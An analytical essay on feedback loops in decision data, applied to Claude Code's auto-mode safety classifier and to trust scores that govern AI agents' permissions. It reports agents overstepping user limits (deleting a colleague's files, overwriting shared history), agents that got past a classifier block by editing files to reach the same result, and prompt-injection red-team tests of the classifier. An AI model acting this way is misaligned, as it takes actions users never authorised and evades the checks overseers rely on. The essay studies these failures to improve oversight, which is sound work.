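The patrol shares cancel, which leaves the ratio of the true crime rates. A less wasteful version keeps every record and divides it by the chance that the officer was there to make it. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. With the correction, the urn settled at about the right share for Oakland. PredPol's algorithm also moved to about the right share, but its forecasts were still noisy.

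Crimes that residents report need no such discount, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Including them weakens the loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the busier area a share of about 60% instead of 56.7%. However, this assumes that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes, and weighting by patrols can't correct for differences in reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the actual crime rate.

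Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to recent trouble spots, also produced feedback loops. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias usually grew faster. That growth sometimes reversed as real crime patterns shifted. When the software used data on all types of crime, patrols often drifted towards white neighbourhoods.

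At least one field trial, in Los Angeles, found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. But as Semsar and colleagues note, the trial didn't examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time. The analysts may also have relied on records with the same bias. The loop is well established in theory, but nobody has measured its size in a real city.

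### Outcomes that nobody sees

Police have at least some chance of finding crime in most areas, but in other settings a decision makes the outcome impossible to observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court learns whether that person returns for trial, but if the judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done. Selective labels are outcomes that people can observe only when an earlier decision allows it.

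The released defendants aren't a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them based on something that isn't in the file. One way around this is to compare judges. If cases are assigned to them more or less at random, lenient judges' records show how some of the defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. The comparison reveals nothing about defendants whom every judge would jail.

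Often the data can only give a range, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests to an AI system, allows 900 and finds that 9 of those caused harm. Any number of the 100 blocked requests, from none to all, could also have caused harm if allowed. The harm rate with all 1,000 allowed would therefore be between 0.9% and 10.9%, and only information about the blocked requests can narrow that range.

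Ignoring the blocked cases can be worse than having no data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a case in which every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model rejects one type of applicant, who make up 90% of the total. Retraining on the accepted 10%, who all repay, raises the model's repayment score for their type. This simple model can raise its score for one type only by lowering it for the other, so it ends up giving the rejected applicants the highest probability of default it can.

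### Predictions that change behaviour

The bail decision hides an outcome, but acting on a prediction can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it predicts are risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper uses the term "performative prediction" for a model whose use changes the data that people later use to judge it.

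Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models, and sometimes the predictions stabilize. Suppose the default rate is 4% plus half the rate the bank predicts. A prediction of 4% leads to a default rate of 6%. Retraining raises the prediction to 6%, which leads to a default rate of 7%, then 7.5%, and so on towards 8%, where the predicted and actual rates match. The gap to 8% halves each time because the default rate changes by only half as much as the prediction.

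In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function, which scores the model's errors, is smooth and strongly convex, and if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the loss's slope can change as the data or the model changes. In the bank's case, with squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

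In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least a half and 1 when it is lower, so a model that is repeatedly retrained alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Safeguards could produce the same cycle. A company that predicts attacks might put up defences that stop them, conclude from the lack of attacks that they are rare, and remove the defences, after which the attacks would return.

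A stable result may still be bad. At 8%, the bank's predictions are correct, but its own interest rates cause half the defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the stable model has the largest prediction error of any available model. A steady rate of recorded misuse therefore doesn't show that a company has set its permissions well.

### Two groups of AI users

Suppose two groups of users each send an AI system 100,000 requests a month, and 1 in 1,000 requests from each group is misuse. The company reviews a random 10% of the first group's requests and 30% of the second's, perhaps because of an old complaint. Its reviewers recognise misuse whenever they see it.

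| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Actual misuse | 100 | 100 |
| Requests reviewed | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Misuse recorded | 10 | 30 |
| Misuse per reviewed request | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Recorded misuse ÷ chance of review | 100 | 100 |

A rule that restricts any group with more than 20 recorded cases would restrict only the second group. If the company also divides next month's reviews in proportion to recorded cases, the second group will again get 30,000 of the 40,000. This is the same result as in the urn model with equal crime rates. After a year, the record will show 360 cases for the second group and 120 for the first. The difference only reflects how many requests the company reviewed from each group, though it looks like strong evidence against the second. The right measure of exposure here is the number of requests reviewed.

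Dividing by the chance of detection gives the right answer in the last row, but only because the company reviewed requests at random within each group. If its reviewers had picked the first group's most suspicious 10% and caught 60 of the 100 cases, dividing by 10% would give 600. The estimate also gets less reliable as the company reviews fewer requests. Its typical error is about 15 cases with 30% reviewed and 30 cases with 10%. With 1% reviewed, the typical error is about 100 cases, as large as the true figure.

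If the company instead blocks the second group from a capability, for example by refusing its biology questions, the group's recorded misuse of it drops to zero and the block looks like a success. But the group's harmless requests disappear from the record too, so no evidence can build up that would clear the group. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem inside an AI agent, where a fast component decides which proposed actions to carry out. If it wrongly gives an action a low score, the action never happens, so the score may never be corrected.

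A company that acts only on its record will tend to correct permissions that are too wide, since these eventually cause visible harm, but leave in place those that are too narrow, which produce no data.

### Random audits

The US tax authority, the IRS, faces a similar problem. Auditing suspicious returns teaches it little about other taxpayers, so it also audits some returns at random. According to *Tax Administration*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the IRS selected about 47,000 returns for the 2001 tax year because its last detailed study dated from the late 1980s.

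Random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, calls them "guinea pigs" who lose time and money and may suffer emotionally. These audits also miss some violations, and GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that the IRS adjusts its estimates to account for them.

For the AI company, reviewing 10,000 random requests at two minutes each takes 333 hours, finds about 10 cases of misuse, and means reading thousands of innocent people's conversations. Research on insurance fraud offers a compromise that requires less review. Insurers often investigate only the most suspicious claims, but in simulations by Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*), that approach could fail to reveal the true pattern of fraud. They suggest choosing claims at random, in proportion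 to the predicted chance of fraud. Every claim then has some chance of being investigated, and a claim with a 20% predicted chance of fraud is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a 1% chance.

The company can also audit requests that it blocked. It should choose them at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on the blocking system's own scores, since otherwise the system's most confident mistakes would escape review. This is probably the best place to start, because nobody has to carry out a risky request. But an auditor can only judge whether the request looked legitimate, not what the user would have done with the answer.

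### Limited trials, and when to rule them out

To learn that, the company has to allow some of the requests. It could make exploratory grants, which give access to a small random sample mainly to learn from the results. Suppose it blocks 20,000 requests of one type each month and starts allowing 1% of them. After 15 months it has 3,000 outcomes. If none was harmful, the rule of three puts the harm rate below 0.1%.

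If the true harm rate equals the target, a trial as long as the rule requires will cause three harms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. This holds however strict the target is, because a stricter target means fewer harms per use but requires proportionally more uses. Before starting, the company should therefore ask whether it could accept a few harms of this kind.

The company could run a trial if the harm at stake were bad refunds, but not if a single harm might be a mass poisoning, even if it promised to stop after the first one. The victims of a cyberattack, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, would never have agreed to the risk. A trial is also hard to justify when the company would be unlikely to notice the harm, since it would run the risk and learn nothing.

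Doctors who predict recovery after a cardiac arrest also face this limit. If they expect a patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. Doctors can't randomize that decision to improve a model. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) instead asks experts to estimate what would have happened, and evaluates these uncertain cases separately from those with known outcomes. The experts' estimates are weaker evidence than real outcomes because the experts may share the treating doctors' errors.

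Expert judgement can still narrow the range. In the earlier example, if specialists are confident that between 5 and 30 of the 100 blocked requests were harmful, the overall harm rate lies between 1.4% and 3.9%, rather than between 0.9% and 10.9%. Valdrighi and colleagues retrain their model on roughly the worst case within such a range. They prove that the retrained model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that complete data would produce, and the bound is tighter when fewer cases are blocked or the range is narrower. In their lending simulation, it performed almost as well as a model trained on complete data.

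Unlike the doctors, an AI company can let the model answer a blocked request and have specialists read the answer without sending it to the user. If the answer contains nothing dangerous, the block was a false positive, and the company has learned this without exposing anyone to the risk.

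## Coding agents: replacing approval prompts on the evidence

Coding agents write software by editing files and running commands, which can also delete data, send files to the internet or change a live website. These commands take effect as soon as they run, whereas specialists can read a withheld answer before anyone uses it. The permission in question is to run commands without a person approving each one. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this permission the default for subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, and published its evidence.

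### Manual approval, no approval and auto mode

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its unrestricted mode, almost everything runs immediately. Auto mode is between the two, with a second AI model acting as a safety classifier that checks actions in place of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained the design in March 2026. Reading files and editing files within the project skip the classifier, since users can review those edits later. Most other actions go through a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the classifier runs again with step-by-step reasoning. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions. It excludes the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and the files and web pages the agent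 has read, which could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The drawback is that the classifier may lack the information to tell whose file a command would delete.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. This fallback is outcome-based access on a small scale, because each block is a precursor and enough of them narrow the agent's permission. But the fallback counts only blocks, so it misses dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allows.

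In March, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change didn't give the agent permission to overwrite the shared history.

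Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people check.

### Why a 97% approval rate says little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic attributes the difference to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start approving them without reading.

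Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in unrestricted mode, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically. Without auto mode, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people were reading the prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refuses only those would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100%. Most of the 3% that users refused were probably harmless commands that they didn't want for other reasons. Measuring how well people review requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

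### The planted commands

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

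| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the testers may not have behaved like ordinary users. They weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. They also lacked a developer's knowledge of the project, such as which files a colleague still needs. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

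Approval fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That drop is consistent with fatigue, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. But even early on, testers missed about 83%. Many of them probably didn't recognise the danger or didn't care about it in a test environment, and showing them fewer prompts would fix neither problem.

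The study also didn't measure how often either side refused harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-positive rate from March suggests that Anthropic's classifier was much more selective, at least on work by Anthropic's own staff.

The testers' low catch rate is a problem for any rule that widens an agent's permissions after a run of approvals, because a long run may just mean that the reviewer isn't paying attention. Taneja and Weber's threshold of 59 clean approvals rules out a failure rate above 5% only if the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices 13.6% of failures, the rate could still be as high as 36% after 59 approvals, and it takes about 440 to rule out a rate above 5%.

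### The flagged sessions

The tester study measured how well people and the classifier spot danger, but not how much harm each lets through in real work. To measure that harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

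Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested. These figures are the closest thing to an outcome record in the announcement, which doesn't report the exposure.

The percentages describe flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how often its systems flag sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly more dangerous per session despite its lower percentage. Auto mode is safer per session only if its sessions are less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. A difference that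 large seems unlikely, but it could arise if, for instance, a blocked action made a flag more likely. Auto sessions probably also contain more actions, so comparing harm per action would favour auto mode more than comparing harm per session.

A more serious problem is that users chose their own mode. Anthropic had told them in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, a larger share of manual sessions than of auto sessions involved live systems, so manual sessions would show more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. Bail data have the same problem, because the defendants whom judges release already differ from those they detain.

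The change of default offers a better comparison. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set something else, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm between the two groups over the following weeks. Few of the users who switched to auto mode would have done so because of the work they were doing that day.

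The grading may also favour auto mode. In March, the classifier's typical mistake was to infer consent the user had not given. A grading model with the same weakness would count some unrequested harm as requested. This would affect auto sessions most, because the harms that remain in them are the ones the classifier has already misjudged. Anthropic could test this by having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

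### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also brought in two outside companies. One of them, the British AI safety firm Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across two sets of attacks, one of which Anthropic never saw. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems real, but the attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

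Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions in material that an agent reads could make it do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without these safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. Neither company's test included human reviewers, so neither is evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval.

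### Independent tests

Anthropic was judging its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic staff told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Their willingness to take the same risk as customers suggests that Anthropic believes its own evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger.

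Independent researchers can't repeat the comparison of flagged sessions, because this kind of monitoring depends on private data (Lim and Neo 2026, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*). They have had to build their own tests instead, and auto mode does much worse on these than on Anthropic's.

The first, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), came out in April, before Anthropic changed the default. It tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that edits to project files skip the classifier, and these made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. Agents that couldn't find the expected command for a task often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the actions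 that went too far among those it did check.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 tasks to a newer version of Claude Code and two rival agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that some belong to a colleague. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits (54%) and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within them (37%). The automatic checkers in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of actions beyond the limits. The 54% figure is rough, because Claude Code's classifier approved 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in two further runs.

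Most of these misses came from missing information rather than poor judgement. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%. When the agents restarted the tasks with the rules stated, none of them tried to go beyond the limits.

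A classifier can also lack information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running a standard command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The command runs whatever instructions the project contains, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. On 682 tasks with a hazard of some kind, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. These figures don't measure Claude Code as Anthropic sells it, since the researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier. They also ran the no-approval condition in different software.

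They then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated environment, shows the effects to a model and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Harm fell to 10.0% with the same agent and decision model. Better information may therefore improve auto mode more than a more capable classifier would.

None of these three tests included human reviewers, so people might have done no better. But the tests help explain why auto mode did so well in Anthropic's tester study. The planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, which suits a classifier whose input is mostly commands. The testers were also working on unfamiliar code, so they lacked the advantage developers have from knowing things about their own projects that they never wrote down.

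### Where manual review still makes sense

Total harm also depends on how much the agent does, and auto mode lets it work for longer. If people miss 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier misses 17%, auto mode still reduces harm unless it leads agents to attempt about five times as many dangerous commands. If the classifier misses 54%, as it did on the vague requests, that threshold falls to 1.6 times. It would be lower still for a reviewer more careful than the testers. Auto mode therefore seems a reasonable default for people who would otherwise click through the prompts or turn them off, probably most users. The case is much weaker for an engineer who knows a live system well and reads each command.

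Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This helps only if they read the prompts, and the tester study suggests they will read less carefully when there are many. Users can keep the number low by staying in auto mode and adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask before certain commands, such as those that publish code.

Users can also state limits in the conversation, and the classifier blocks actions that break them, according to Anthropic's documentation. However, a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so a permanent rule is safer.

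Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, though organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic can also turn it off from its own servers, which lets the company withdraw this permission quickly if the record gets worse.

### Growing trust, or habit?

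People were giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

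Anthropic suggests that users steadily came to trust the agent, and moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Some of its internal data support this: between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better results would be a good reason to give an agent more freedom, but Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent damages something along the way. The study also has no comparable results for the public users whose use of auto-approval it measured.

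The rise may have other explanations. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, and people who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have needed time to change the setting.

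The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. Users who have turned off approvals can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it instead. The extra interruptions could therefore just replace refusals. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic did not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, and a person watching would often be too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

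People also seem to supervise agents less where supervision is tedious, rather than where the agent has proved safe. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks aren't always riskier, but Anthropic's examples of them include finding unknown security flaws in software.

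Convenience and habit therefore probably explain at least as much of the rise in auto-approval as good results do. If users' trust depended on results, those whose agent had just deleted the wrong files would use auto-approval less over the following weeks than similar users without such trouble. Anthropic could check this because it can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time.

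## Trust scores that raise or lower an agent's permissions

People who use coding agents often widen the agents' permissions for convenience. A trust score is meant to base that decision on evidence. Software computes the score from an agent's past results and uses it to raise or lower the agent's permissions. The arithmetic is simple and several developers have published designs, but there is almost no evidence yet that agents with high scores go on to do less harm.

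### Counting successes and failures

*Earned Autonomy* describes a system Schachter built for agents that handle support tickets, expenses and emails. For each type of task, the system keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape, and both start at 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely. In the simplest version, each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the average estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β).

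Suppose the online shop from the first section scores its help-desk agent this way. After 200 clean sessions of answering questions about orders, α is 201 and β is 1, so the average estimate of the failure rate is 1/202, or 0.5%. The 95% upper bound is higher. When β is 1, the chance that the true success rate lies below s is s^α, so the bound comes from:

s²⁰¹ = 0.05

s = 0.05^(1/201) ≈ 0.985

The agent could still fail in about 1.5% of sessions, which matches the rule of three. The shop keeps separate counts for two other tasks:

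| Task | Clean sessions | Failures | Average failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering order questions | 200 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Changing delivery addresses | 60 | 1 | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| Paying refunds | 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 24% |

If the shop lets the agent act alone once the upper bound is below 2%, only order questions qualify. An agent with no failures reaches that threshold after 148 sessions.

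Old evidence should count for less, because the shop's products and customers change. While the agent isn't doing the task, the shop could gradually reduce its count of clean sessions, at a rate that halves the count every 60 days. After 26 idle days, the 200 sessions would count as 148, and the agent would lose its permission if it stayed idle any longer. After 60 days they would count as 100, and the agent would need 48 more clean sessions to get the permission back. An agent that did a task once a month would never have a count above 3.4, so a person would always have to check its work.

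A failure after 200 clean sessions raises the bound to 2.3%, and the agent loses its permission until it completes 34 more clean sessions. That seems reasonable if the agent gave a customer the wrong delivery date, but not if it emailed the customer database to a stranger. Serious failures therefore need a separate rule. The shop could withdraw the permission at once, find the cause, and restart the count from zero, so the agent would need 148 clean sessions instead of 34.

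Schachter's own threshold is much looser. His agents can act alone in a category once their average success rate is at least 85% and a measure of uncertainty is low enough. Twelve approvals in a row satisfy both conditions, although the true failure rate could still be 21%. A separate check on the stakes of each action can send that action to a person.

### The Progressive Trust draft

The most detailed proposal is *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its starting point is that an agent with 200 successful sessions usually holds the same credential as one that started yesterday. Progressive Trust would give each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5:

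| Measure | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | High confidence in actions that the permission system allows | High confidence in actions that it refuses |
| Judgment | Asking for help with an action that a person then stops or redirects | Asking about trivial matters, or not asking when unsure |
| Effectiveness | Reaching the goal of the session | Breaking policy, or running out of time |
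| Precision | Rarely having to undo its own decisions | Undoing them often, with a score of zero at 5% of steps |
| Adaptability | Succeeding after a refusal by changing its approach | Repeating the refused action |

All the evidence must come from a log that a separate control program signs and the agent cannot edit. An agent's authority has up to three levels. The software recommends moving up one level when all five scores meet their thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. A person must approve every increase, and operators cannot turn off this requirement.

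The software recommends a reduction if any score falls below its threshold, if a strongly negative event occurs, or if long disuse has lowered the overall score too far. Idle scores drift back towards 0.5, with half-lives of 30 to 60 days. Operators can automate only the least urgent reductions, so an agent that has just committed a serious violation may keep its authority until someone responds. Automating the most urgent reductions instead would be safer, because wrongly pausing an agent usually only delays its work.

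The evidence requirement is also weak. Twenty clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate of about 13%, and a session may contain nothing relevant to a particular score. In Sato's illustrative example, a booking agent is promoted after 30 sessions with a judgment score of 0.88, despite having asked for help only three times.

None of the five scores measures harm directly, which is a more basic problem. The self-assessment score compares the agent's confidence with what the permission system allows, so a harmful action that the system permits counts in the agent's favour. The precision score falls when the agent undoes a mistake, but not when a mistake goes unnoticed.

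The judgment score could also discourage agents from asking for help. If a person approves a request within 30 seconds, the score falls slightly, on the assumption that the question was trivial. But tired reviewers also approve quickly, as the coding-agent evidence suggests. If nobody answers an urgent request, the agent receives a strongly negative mark even though it was right to ask.

The IETF's website lists Sato's Progressive Trust as an individual draft, a type that anyone can submit, rather than a standard. The current version expires in March 2027. The draft reports no tests, and some of its rules conflict. One forbids an idle score from rising, while another makes idle scores below 0.5 rise towards 0.5. In the booking example, the agent undoes one of 47 steps and gets a precision score of 0.90, but the default formula gives 0.57. A second IETF draft on trust scores, AGTP-TRUST, is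 at an earlier stage and lists the method for computing scores as a placeholder.

### Graduated autonomy and risk limits

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon Web Services, describes a design that automates promotion as well as demotion. The design gives an agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%.

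Every agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read and list data. At a trust score of 41 it can also write, with human approval for high-risk actions. At 71 it can run and modify things while the system flags anomalies, and at 91 it has full access, with audits only afterwards. To move up, an agent must stay at least five points above the new tier's minimum for a full window of 50 actions. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or if the system detects hidden instructions from an attacker. The system enforces each tier's limits outside the agent's own program, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation.

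The window is short for such large permissions, since even 100 clean actions don't rule out a failure rate of 3%. The weights are also lenient. When operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, the system caps its safety score at 70. With full marks elsewhere, the agent could still score 94 overall, far above the 76 it needs to leave the tier in which people approve high-risk actions. Only a safety floor above 70 would stop it, and AWS does not say where the floor is set or report any test results.

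*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes combining earned autonomy with a risk score for each request. The score would depend on how sensitive the data are, whether the action is reversible, how unusual it is for that agent, and whether it fits the assigned task. Sending an email is normally routine, but sending financial projections to an outsider at an odd hour is not, even though both need the same permission. A separate model, isolated from anything that might have misled the agent, would check whether high-risk requests fit the task. Kurtz and Krawiecka say controlled trials are needed before anyone can set the weights and thresholds with confidence.

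*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tests a related system that uses past runs to limit what an agent does within a single task. The software groups similar tasks and records how many tool calls, changes and tokens normal runs needed. It sets each limit at the 95th percentile of those counts. When a new run exceeds a limit, the software holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider. It also enforces limits taken from the user's request, such as the one address the agent may email.

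They tested this on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers hid instructions in the material the agent read. On the hardest set, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent completed slightly more of its tasks. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

Most of the improvement came from limits based on the user's request rather than on past runs. On one of the four sets, limits from the request cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding limits from past runs cut them to 1.4%, but also reduced the share of attacked tasks the agent completed from 63.0% to 57.3%. Attackers who tailored their instructions to the system succeeded more often, up to 15.7% of the time in one domain, mainly because they could alter the descriptions of the agent's tools. Protecting those descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%.

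These results show that past runs can help detect an attack, but not that a trust score works, because Du and colleagues' system never gives an agent more authority for good results. To test a trust score, researchers would have to compute it from runs in one period and check whether agents with higher scores caused less harm in the next, on tasks of similar difficulty.

### How a score misleads

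**An agent can earn permission for hard tasks by doing easy ones.** If the shop pooled 190 order questions with 10 refunds, all clean, the upper bound would be 1.5%, but for refunds alone it is 24%. Schachter started with one score per agent and found that agents trusted with routine work went on to take new, risky actions unsupervised. Sato computes scores across all of an agent's work but recommends separate records for different types of work. Even with separate records, an agent's owner could raise its score by running hundreds of the easiest tasks in a category before a difficult one.

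**A success rate counts small and serious failures the same.** Suppose one agent fails in 2% of sessions at a cost of $5 per failure, and another fails in 0.1% at a cost of $10,000 per failure. The second has the better success rate but loses an average of $10 per session, 100 times as much as the first. A trust score should weight failures by their cost, and a separate rule should cover harms too serious to average.

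**People may approve poor work after fixing it.** Some of Schachter's agents reached the highest level of autonomy even though people were rewriting the agents' drafts before approving them. He now gives full credit only for unedited drafts and counts an approval as half a failure if the person changed more than 70% of the text. He considers this his most useful improvement.

**An agent can keep its trust score after its underlying model changes.** Sato's draft ties the record to the agent's identity and has no rule for a change of model. AWS repeats its tests, including simulated attacks, whenever the operator changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, but an update that the model's supplier makes without notice may not trigger new tests. Schachter's system treats its scores as less certain after a model change.

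He also reports that one agent's emails got worse after such an update, and that within two weeks its score fell so low that it lost permission to send them on its own. He attributes the drop to the gradual discounting of old evidence. But he says the discount applies only to scores that have been idle for a week, so rejected drafts may have contributed more. This is still a useful example of a trust score helping to detect a fault in real use, though it comes from one developer's account of his own system.

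**A new identity can erase a bad record.** Under Progressive Trust, an agent with scores of 0.3 would gain by registering again and starting at 0.5. AWS avoids this by starting every agent at the lowest level, but this also restricts well-behaved new agents, because any new agent could be a bad one returning under another name. Kurtz and Krawiecka want every agent to have a named human owner, so that a shop could also check how the owner's previous agents had behaved.

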